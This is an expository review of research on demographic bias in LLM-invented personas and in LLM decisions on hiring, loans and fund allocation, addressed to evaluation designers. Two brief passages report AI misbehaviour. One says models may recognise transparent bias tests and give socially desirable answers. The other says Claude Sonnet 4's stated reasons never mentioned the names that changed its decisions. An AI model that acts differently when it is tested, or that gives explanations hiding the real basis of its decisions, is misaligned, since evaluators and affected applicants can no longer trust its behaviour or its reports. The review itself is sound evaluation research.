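The models over-represented Asian workers by 12 points on average, but by only 3.4 points at the median occupation. When van der Linden and colleagues analysed the models separately, three of the four slightly under-represented Asian workers at the median. Much of the surplus comes from a handful of professions in which nearly all the invented workers were Asian, whereas the models invented few Asian workers in most jobs. The Asian share of biologists was 87 points higher in Mistral's output than in the real workforce, and DeepSeek's Asian share of librarians was 82 points too high.

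Exaggeration is a more serious problem for a test designer than a uniform shift. A uniform shift changes the characters' demographics by a similar amount in every condition, but exaggeration ties demographics to the job, so two conditions with different jobs will also differ in demographics.

The results for gender are starker. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. GPT-4 was almost as uniform: more than 90% of its profiles shared a gender in 31 of the 41 occupations. Gemini varied more but still passed 90% in 20 occupations. Van der Linden and colleagues call this behaviour modal, meaning the model repeats the most likely answer instead of reproducing the range of people who do the job.

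The majority gender among the personas sometimes contradicts the stereotype for the job. In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, most personas had the opposite gender to most real workers, and in 20 of these 27, a male-dominated job became mostly female. About 23% of American chefs are women, for instance, but women made up between 59% and 100% of the invented chefs, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that efforts to make models less biased have overcorrected, which is plausible, but they did not test this explanation.

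The gender of invented software developers depends heavily on the model. Women make up 20% of developers in the real workforce but 85% in Gemini's profiles. In Voss's trial, Claude gave all 100 developers a man's name. A researcher who expected models to follow the stereotype of the male developer would be right about Claude but badly wrong about Gemini. In reality, male developers earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones, but three of the four models gave both the same salary.

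The most extreme racial result is for housekeepers. The racial mix of Gemini's personas was more realistic overall than the other models', but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Across all four models, the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points higher than in reality, which implies that roughly half of real housekeepers are Hispanic.

The study used one prompt, which explicitly asked for gender and ethnicity. A model that has to fill in a field for ethnicity may behave differently from one that only needs a name for a story. The four models are no longer the newest. The profiles included ages, but the paper analyses only race, gender and salary.

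### Personality, race and extra detail

A personality description can also act as a demographic cue. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test and asked them to invent a person to match each set, including the person's age, gender, race, job, religion and politics. The answers came from an earlier simulation with GPT-4o.

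The average age was between 28 and 32. Most of the personas lived in big American cities and had jobs that require a lot of education, and none were Muslim or Jewish. Most were white, and three of the five models produced no Black personas at all. The models differed much more on gender, as these percentages from Amidei and colleagues show:

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Non-binary when Psychoticism is at its maximum |
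|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 45 | 29 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 9 | 3 | 62 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 78 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for Psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Two models then made nearly all their personas non-binary, while the share of men in Llama 3.1 70B's personas rose from 78% to 94%. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to being non-binary or LGBTQ+. Raising Neuroticism had milder effects. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the share of women rose from 88% to 98%.

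These models are older, and few evaluations specify a character by test scores, but many specify a temperament. A researcher who asks a generator for hostile users in one condition and friendly users in the other may get two groups that also differ in gender.

Other details in a description can also introduce cues. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with 756 passages that 126 Americans wrote about themselves. People and models answered the same six questions, such as what an average day is like. The models first received the race of the person they were to portray, sometimes with age, gender, job and other facts.

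The researchers looked for the words that most distinguished each group's personas from the white ones. For Black personas they included "Atlanta", "jazz" and "resilience", for Asian personas "immigrant" and "kimchi", and for Hispanic personas "abuela" and "salsa". The white personas' distinctive words included "hiking" and "Midwest". Real people of every race wrote mostly about work, family and the things they like. The models kept using the racial vocabulary even when they were given a full profile.

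Minority personas also resembled one another more than white personas did. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the average distance between passages from the same group. When the models were given only the race, the average distance was 1.68 for white personas, 1.39 for Black ones and 1.11 for Asian ones. For the human passages, it was between 1.86 and 1.97 for each group.

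The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people, because the instructions told the models to be a person of a particular race, whereas the survey asked people to describe themselves. But evaluation designers often give a generator this sort of instruction when they want a diverse cast. A scenario may then mention jazz or hiking as a filler detail, and the hobby will suggest the same group as the name.

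In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether more detailed persona descriptions make a model's writing more varied. They took 100 detailed personas, such as a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers, and cut each one down to its first few words ("a PR manager"). They then had two large models answer 100 creative-writing prompts as each persona, using both the long and the short version.

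Kambhatla and colleagues measured repetition partly by how much a computer can compress the responses, since repetitive text compresses better. For Llama 3.3 70B, the compression ratio was 2.77 with no persona and 2.71 with either short or detailed personas. For DeepSeek-V3, it was 2.36 with no persona, 2.30 with short personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. Personas therefore reduced repetition slightly, and the added detail made almost no further difference. They also found that prompts written by models from personas were more repetitive than prompts written by people.

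These measures cover wording, so they don't show whether the detailed personas led to a wider range of genders or ages. They do weaken one reason for including so much detail, since each extra hobby or job title adds little variety and is another possible demographic cue.

### When the name depends on the role

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model is more likely to accuse plumbers than software developers of padding an invoice, and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 invent the suspects. If Claude names them as it did for Voss, every developer will be called Marcus Chen and every plumber will have a name like Frank Kowalski. All the suspects will be men, but 100% of the developers and none of the plumbers will have a Chinese surname, the largest imbalance that the bias formula allows.

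If the model accuses the plumbers more often, the cause could be their job, the ethnicity their names suggest, or their perceived class. No statistical adjustment can separate these, because the data include no developer called Kowalski and no plumber called Chen. The researcher didn't choose to link job and ethnicity, and may not notice the link because each scenario looks reasonable by itself.

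Name concentration does less harm when every role gets the same name, as in the test where every thief was called Margaret. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that banning a model's most common names mostly makes it settle on new ones.

The choice of generator can also change the result of a test. If a second team used Gemini 2.5 to generate the personas for the invoice test, its developers might be mostly women. That team would then measure the effects of occupation and gender together, while the first team measured occupation and ethnicity together. The two teams could reach opposite conclusions about plumbers even though they tested the same model. Similarly, if one team updates its generator between rounds of testing, a change in the scores might come from the new personas rather than the model under test.

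None of these studies had models write evaluation scenarios, and a generator given a detailed brief may invent different people. The names will also go out of date quickly, as Elena Vasquez already has. A designer therefore has to recount the names in each condition whenever the generator changes.

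## Job applicants judged by language models

An uneven mix of names distorts a test only if the model being tested responds to names. Most of the evidence on whether models do comes from hiring studies, which repeat the résumé experiments with a model in place of the employer. In these studies, some models favoured white men, others favoured women and Black applicants, and a few hardly reacted. The studies differed in the tasks they set, the names they used and how much information about the job they gave the models, and each of these differences can change the result.

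### Scoring one applicant at a time

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as job offers, loans, visas and parole. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person being judged. One version of each question stated the person's race, gender and age. Another stated the age but used a name to suggest race and gender.

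The model answering the questions was Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023 and has since withdrawn. Tamkin and colleagues recorded how likely it was to answer yes, and compared groups by log-odds:

**discrimination score = log-odds of "yes" for a group − log-odds of "yes" for a 60-year-old white man**

A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%, but a 95% chance only to about 98%. So in a yes-or-no task, a name matters mostly for borderline applicants.

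Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people of every non-white group, and less likely for people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when a name replaced the explicit label, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the questions in an emotional style widened the gaps and rewriting them as a dry bulleted list narrowed them, but neither changed their direction. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographics, lowered the average score to about 0.15, and the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

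In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the real applications of 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district, including transcripts of their recorded interviews. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the unaltered applications. GPT-3.5 gave women and minority applicants the top rating more often, but the estimates were imprecise, and those applicants may have been better qualified.

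To separate the two explanations, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed the name, pronouns and titles to match the group, and drew the applicant's college at random from three Texas universities. Each model rated the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

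The models generally rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above white ones. Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, though they ran these checks only on GPT-3.5. The published version of their study covers eleven models. According to its supplemental material, the resulting differences in hiring rates were a few percentage points, and were largest when only applicants with the top rating were hired.

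An, Huang and colleagues also had models score applicants individually in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). An early version of the paper with the same title (2024) describes a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned names to fictitious résumés, about 361,000 in total according to their summary in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. The models favoured women, as in the Texas study, but put Black men at a disadvantage.

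The two studies may disagree about Black men because they used different jobs, résumés and names. Both included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the models and the basic task don't obviously explain the disagreement. The analysis may also matter, because Gaebler and colleagues estimated one overall effect of race and one of gender. If a model raises scores for Black women and lowers them for Black men, those estimates can show a small advantage for Black applicants overall and hide the penalty for Black men.

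### Proposing a salary

A salary offer can vary by any amount, and a prompt often omits the facts that would determine it. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for numbers such as the salary to offer a new lawyer, the price to pay for a used bicycle, and a person's chance of winning an election or a chess match. They wrote 14 such situations at three levels of detail, making 42 prompt templates. They ran each template 100 times with each of 40 names, collecting 168,000 answers from their main model, an early version of GPT-4.

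The model gave the best outcomes overall to White men's names and the worst to Black women's names. Five other models showed similar patterns. The one consistent exception was basketball, where the model favoured Black players.

Adding a description of the person or item sometimes shrank the gap and sometimes enlarged it. For house purchases, the extra detail created a racial gap that was absent without it. Some of GPT-4's explanations included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Giving a relevant number, such as the candidate's previous salary or the car's guide price, was far more effective and eliminated most of the gaps.

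The model seems to have used the name to guess missing facts. Asking what to offer someone encourages a model to predict what similar people earn, and Black women in the United States earn less on average than white men. Asking it to rate a teacher's qualifications encourages this kind of prediction much less. This probably explains some of the contrast with the Texas study, although neither study tested it directly.

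Salinas and colleagues chose first names that Gaddis had found to signal race reliably, but gave every Black character the surname Washington and every white character the surname Becker. They showed that the result did not depend on a few first names, but that check cannot separate the effect of race from an effect of the two surnames.

### Ranking résumés by similarity

Some hiring software compares résumés with the job description instead of asking a model to judge them. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, and finds the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of the job description. The name is part of the résumé, so changing it shifts the numbers slightly. If the employer looks only at the closest matches, a tiny shift can move an applicant above or below the cut-off.

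Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, all built on Mistral 7B, with 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, because Black and white Americans are about equally likely to have it. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés closest to it and checked whether any group was over-represented.

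White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In comparisons between Black men's and white men's names, the white men's names had the advantage in every occupation with every model.

But Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a huge collection of text, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they repeated the tests with white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

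Both sets of names are defensible, since the first is closer to the applicants an employer would see and the second better separates race from familiarity. A headline about racial bias that quotes only the first set's results mixes the effects of race and familiarity. Name frequency may matter for other models too. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence, and found that a name's popularity influenced the choice more than the race it suggested did.

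### Choosing between two people

Two applicants can receive the same rating, but when a model must pick one, even a slight preference may decide the choice. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models pairs of documents, one about a man and one about a woman, and asked them to pick one. Being picked was good for the person in half of the 24 scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the rest, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair ran twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so that a stronger document would help the man and the woman equally.

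The models picked the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 favourable decisions. The documents for these decisions gave each person's name and, in a separate field, their gender. When Rozado removed the gender field, the share fell to 54.1%, which left about two-thirds of the excess over an even split. He thinks the names still signalled gender. In the unfavourable scenarios, the models picked men by a slight majority of 51.3%.

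Ethnicity made much less difference. The models selected white candidates for favourable outcomes slightly less often when the documents stated ethnicity, and selection rates were roughly equal when names were the only cue to it.

Position in the prompt had about as large an effect as gender. The models picked the candidate who appeared first for favourable outcomes 57.2% of the time. A test that always describes the director before the trainee therefore has a confound, even if both have the same name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication which found that the choice between rating and ranking can matter as much as the names.

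### One model, several directions

| Study | Task | Models tested | Who did better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Yes or no about one person | Claude 2.0 | Women, non-binary and non-white people did better; people over 60 did worse |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | 11 models from 2023 and 2024 | Women and minority applicants did better |
| An and colleagues | Score for one résumé | Several, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | Women did better; Black men did worse |
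| Salinas and colleagues | Salary, price or probability | Six, including GPT-4 and PaLM-2 | White men did best; Black women did worst |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranking by text similarity | Three built on Mistral 7B | Male names did better; white names did too, except when they were as rare as the Black ones |
| Rozado | Choice between two people | 20 models | Women did better when being picked was good |

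Newer models have replaced all those named in this table, some of which, such as Claude 2.0 and PaLM-2, are no longer available. The first five rows are still useful as evidence of how much test design can matter, but they do not provide estimates for current models.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, argue that the direction of hiring bias depends on the model's release date. They followed the method of Kline and colleagues, using 14 models in place of employers. Each model saw a job posting and one applicant, and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen. The researchers tested each model on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

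GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white names than for Black ones, and 1.92 points more often for men than for women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and two more favoured them by amounts that could be due to chance, given how many models were tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

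The comparison among the later models is convincing, but one model is weak evidence for a claim about 2023. Tamkin and colleagues found the opposite bias in Claude 2.0, also from that year. GPT-3.5's own results vary, so knowing only that a test used it isn't enough to predict whom it favoured. It favoured white men's names in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no task and in Salinas and colleagues' requests for numbers, but it rated women and minority teachers higher in Texas. OpenAI released several versions under that name, which may account for part of the difference.

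The reason newer models favour women and Black applicants is uncertain. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias during post-training went too far. Tamkin and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for Claude 2.0, and added that the people who rated its answers in training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter. None of the studies tested these explanations by retraining a model.

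Gao and colleagues' paired design also reveals something that the average gap hides. The gap depends only on the pairs in which the two names received different answers:

**gap = (pairs where only the white name got a yes − pairs where only the Black name did) ÷ all pairs**

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and the name made no difference in about 94% of pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, changing the name changed the answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of those changes helped the Black name and 1,460 helped the white one, so most of them cancelled out and the gap was only 3 points.

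Someone auditing for discrimination will care most about the 3 points. In a test of something else, the 15% also matters, because it shows how often an incidental name can change an individual result. Some of those changes may be due more to the particular names than to race. Whether there is a name at all can also matter. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models scored the named ones lower and others scored them higher. If a scenario names the director but calls the other person "a trainee", that difference could affect the comparison.

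### Adding a real company

Evaluation designers often add details about an employer to make a prompt realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that these details can bring out a bias that a simpler test misses. They changed the names and pronouns in real résumés from IT workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate.

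Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. One was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, stressed that the model must not discriminate for or against any group. A third told the model to check for hidden assumptions. The fourth and longest was a short essay on fair hiring.

The bare prompt contained little beyond the résumé. The realistic one described mid-level IT jobs at Meta in San Francisco, Palo Alto or Seattle, and included text about the company's culture from its careers page. Other versions named General Motors or Palantir instead. In some versions, the company had more than 200 applicants for ten interviews and wanted only the top 10%.

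These are the results for Meta, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model offered more interviews to Black candidates than to white candidates with the same résumé.

| Model | Gap, bare prompt (points) | Gap, Meta details (points) | Interviewed, bare prompt (%) | Interviewed, Meta details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80 | 49 |
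| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95 | 80 |

Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. GPT-4o was an exception, favouring women by nearly 4 points even with the bare prompt. For comparison, An and colleagues, who used job descriptions and locations, found gaps that Karvonen and Marks describe as 1 to 2%.

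The increase is partly explained by how many candidates the models accepted. With the bare prompt, they accepted most candidates, so a favourable name had little room to help. With the company details, they accepted fewer, which left more candidates near the borderline. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, which still accepted the most candidates, also had the smallest gaps.

Log-odds allow for this, which is why Tamkin and colleagues used them. Calculated from the acceptance rates, Mistral's gap in log-odds is about 0.17 with the bare prompt and 0.49 with the Meta details. Claude Sonnet 4's grows from under 0.1 to about 0.4. The extra strictness therefore accounts for some of the change, but the names also had more influence when the Meta details were included.

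Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it. Palantir's page produced a bias in the same direction. Asking the models to write out brief reasoning before answering reduced the racial gap to 4 points or less, but the gap rose to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also included an instruction to select only the top 10% of candidates. (The Claude figures here come from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under that instruction.) It would be hard to predict which combination of details will produce bias.

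Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem either. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4, the name and pronouns changed the decision on 63 résumés, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. The model said it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her military IT experience would transfer to a private company. It said it rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly military.

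A line about a college produced a gap even when résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions by an average of 7.6 points. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also suggest prestige or a region, but many prompt writers would add such a line only as filler.

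Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal calculations. As a model reads, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers ran texts about Black and white people through the model and averaged the points for each group. The line between the two averages gives a direction associated with race. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every point to the midpoint between the groups along that direction and leaves the rest alone:

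**v′ = v − (v·u − b)u**

Here v is the original point, u is the race direction (with length 1), v·u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint. The same procedure works for gender.

They found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios, then applied them to the real résumés. The average gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The edit also reduced the gap caused by colleges, which is the best evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges.

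The fix lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. With the Meta details, it also raised the share of candidates Gemma 3 12B would interview from 53% to 67%, so it changed how strict the model was as well as whom it favoured. The fix requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the four open models, and a researcher evaluating Claude or GPT through an ordinary interface can't use it. Even where it is possible, the results would apply to the edited model, which is usually not the one people use.

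The wording of a job advertisement can also affect some racial groups more than others. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in a position. When the advertisement used subtly exclusionary language, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 out of 10 for both women and men. This task differs from choosing whom to hire, and the personas came with explicit racial labels.

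### Checking that a test could find bias

If swapping applicants' names produces no gap in scores, the model may be ignoring names, or the test may be too insensitive to detect their effect. A model that gives every applicant 4 out of 5, for example, will look fair. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models published in July, addressed this problem by including résumés of clearly different quality. The models scored these résumés differently, so their scores could at least vary with the applicant.

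That check is useful but limited. Qualifications may have a much larger effect than names do, if names have any, so a test that detects a difference in qualifications can still miss the effect of a name. A stricter check would deliberately introduce a disparity as small as the one the researchers hope to rule out.

The audit also tested whether bias would appear with weaker candidates, a looser prompt and the kind of "culture fit" language employers use. Gaps by race and gender stayed very small, although the one open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status. These results are more reassuring than a single null result from a bare prompt, but they fit poorly with Karvonen and Marks's findings. Newer models may be less sensitive to names, as GPT-5.4-mini seems to be, or Meta's careers page may have an effect that generic culture-fit language lacks. Running both sets of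 prompts on the same models would help distinguish between these explanations.

The only systematic preference in the audit was for candidates who seemed more experienced. Most of this preference came from how the researchers built the résumés, though it could be mistaken for age bias. Age is hard to vary by itself in an invented career, because an older applicant with a longer work history also has more experience, and one with the same history as a younger applicant has unexplained years in their résumé.

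## Three linked benchmarks and the effect of test format

The hiring studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why their results conflict. Three benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because they share materials. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, June 2026) provides short profiles of fictional applicants. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, July 2026) selects 40 names and tests whether the format of a question changes whom a model favours. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) puts Lukk's names on the *AgentFairBench* profiles and asks about them in three formats.

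### Applicants with no demographic details

The June benchmark has 48 public profiles: 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients, each described in 40 to 75 words. The profiles contain no names, pronouns, ages or places, and no schools or employers that suggest a demographic group. An automatic screen for leftover clues once wrongly flagged the phrase "40-year-old" in a description of a parking structure.

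Morla and colleagues ran each profile under six names, one for each combination of gender and white, Black or Hispanic identity. They used 30 names in all, such as Emily Walsh, Jamal Washington and Maria Rodriguez, and took many of the first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. For each job candidate, the model decided whether to offer an interview and gave a score from 0 to 100. Depending on the prompt, it had to decide directly, reason step by step, or imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic.

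The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested 34 combinations of model, task and instruction. In four of these, the groups' scores differed by enough to count as significant even after a correction for running so many tests. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each. The gap to the highest-scoring group was between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100. (An early draft had reported a much larger disparity, which came from comparing the spread among six groups with the difference between two repeated runs.)

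Scores moved by similar amounts between runs of an identical prompt, with Sonnet's changing by 2.3 points on average. But a small difference in score can matter near a cut-off. When Sonnet decided directly whom to interview, it offered interviews in 24 of 48 decisions (50.0%) for candidates with white men's names and 31 of 48 (64.6%) for those with Black women's names.

The statistical test shows that the groups differ but not which one is lowest, so the direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. Haiku's results narrowly missed significance under two instructions. White men's names came last under one, and Black men's names came last under the other, which had the largest gap in the study.

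White men's names came last both in the 12 original hiring profiles and in 12 that the researchers added later. If names made no difference, white men's names would come last in both sets one time in 36. However, the researchers had not predicted this result, and the chance of any group coming last in both sets is one in six. Pronunciation may also play a part, since human raters found white men's names slightly harder to say than most, and Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest of all. When Morla and colleagues removed everyone called Schroeder, white men's names still came last in three of the four combinations.

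The loan and triage tests found no significant differences. Llama's loan results are the most informative of these. Llama approved 56% of the borderline applicants, compared with Haiku's 94%, so there was plenty of room for a name to change its decision. A clinician who reviewed the profiles pointed out that triage was a poor fit for the test because it sets priorities and doesn't turn patients away.

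### What the names suggest, and whether models act on it

Morla and colleagues also showed each name without a profile to four models and ten volunteers. Every model and volunteer identified the intended race every time. People in Gaddis's surveys did much worse, probably because many of his names were less distinctive and some had no matching surname.

Judgments of status varied far more. The most extreme model rated Black names as lower status 93% of the time, another model never did, and the volunteers did so 56% of the time. No volunteer or model rated a white name as lower status. Ten volunteers are too few to represent the public, but the models differed so much that a researcher who uses one to check what names suggest can't assume another would agree.

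Because Hispanic names also suggested foreign birth, Morla and colleagues don't interpret their results for these names as effects of race. The volunteers assumed that people with Hispanic names were foreign-born 95% of the time, and the two models that answered this question did so 70% and 100% of the time.

These associations affect a test only if the model acts on them. Abdullah X's August study of Chilean surnames, which used its own materials, measured associations and decisions separately in eight models. To measure associations, it gave each model only a surname and had it divide 100 points among possible answers about the prestige of the person's university or the type of school they attended. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status answers 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. When the same model scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid,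 changing an elite surname to a common one moved the score by a hundredth of a point.

Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated at only 0.20 with the effect on decisions. With so few models, the true correlation could be zero or fairly high, so this doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. The evidence on decisions is firmer. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, a limit Abdullah X had set in advance. The other three estimates were imprecise or borderline.

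The applicants' profiles gave evidence on four relevant criteria, which may have made the models less likely to guess from a surname, much as a relevant number did in the study by Salinas and colleagues. Associations with names might have more influence when prompts are vaguer.

Qwen 3.7 Max's scores depended more on whether a name was given than on the name's status. It scored applicants about 3 points lower with an elite or common surname than with no name, and nearly 6 points lower with a rare one.

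### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk suspected that bias studies contradict one another because they use different question formats. To test this, Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent and education, guided by 1.3 million real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

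Lukk chose the names with unusual care, using Elder and Hayes's ratings to find full names that clearly signalled a race, then keeping those whose perceived competence and work ethic were closest to average. This left five names for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, including Emily Johnson, Reginald Washington, Maria Reyes and Kevin Chen. Average perceived competence ranged only from 3.20 to 3.33 across the racial groups, on a five-point scale. Matching names on competence should remove part of the difference in perceived class, but not necessarily all of it.

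When the models rated one appeal at a time, they slightly favoured minority claimants. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 points higher and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked appeals, they placed Asian claimants an average of 0.067 positions below white ones, equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions behind, though that could be chance, and the models showed no significant effect for Black claimants.

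The claim that format reverses bias therefore rests mainly on the results for Asian claimants, whose effects are small in both formats. Black claimants gained the most in the ratings but showed no detectable loss in the rankings.

The contrast between transparent and disguised tests was sharper when models divided money. In the transparent tests, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone an equal share every time. In the disguised tests, each claimant also described a different situation, and Lukk rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each situation. The typical model split the money equally in only 2% of these comparisons by race. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups was $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised ones. With four claimants, the average share is $2,500, so even the larger gap is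 about 5% of a share.

Lukk suggests that models may recognise a transparent test and give the socially desirable answer. But part of the increase may come from how the gap is calculated. Both figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random differences push them above zero instead of cancelling out. Unequal shares leave plenty of room for such differences, which equal shares rule out. Lukk did not report the gap between claimants of the same race, which would have shown how much of the $121 to expect by chance.

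The reason for needing money affected the amount received far more than the name did. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused it. Among claimants with a stigmatised problem such as heavy drinking, those who had started to address it received $795 more than those who had not. If a generator gave such details to one group more often than another, the details could easily outweigh any effect of the names.

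### The same applications in three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also appears in hiring, lending and triage. For each domain, they paired 12 of Morla and colleagues' profiles with all 40 of Lukk's names, making 480 applications, so no group could have stronger applications than another. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

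The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked applications in bundles of four. In a matched bundle, all four applications used the same profile. Some matched bundles had one name from each racial group. Others had four names from the same group, and the applications differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby or the applicant's neighbourhood.

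A disguised bundle contained four profiles of different quality. The names rotated from bundle to bundle so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list. No single prompt looked like a comparison of races, but averaging over many bundles would reveal the effect of race. Vohra and Ravikiran also made placebo bundles in the same way, except that all the names came from one group. They divided these names into arbitrary sets to see how often the method would find a difference where none existed.

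They planned 36 comparisons, which covered Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, in each domain and format. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 tests would produce about two false alarms even if names had no effect, so they used a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences met it. Lukk's reversal did not appear in any domain. Having the models submit their decisions through software functions, as an automated hiring system might, made no detectable difference.

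### Which effects the results exclude

In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half the advantage that Lukk found. In all three domains, the ratings are precise enough to rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's, but they don't show that it is zero. Either the hiring or the lending estimate would be statistically significant if it were the only test, and four of the five models rated Black applicants higher in hiring. Morla and colleagues used the same hiring profiles with different names, and their results also mostly disfavored white men. A very small preference for minority names in ratings therefore seems more likely than none. The preference may also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models do so, the advantage in those models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

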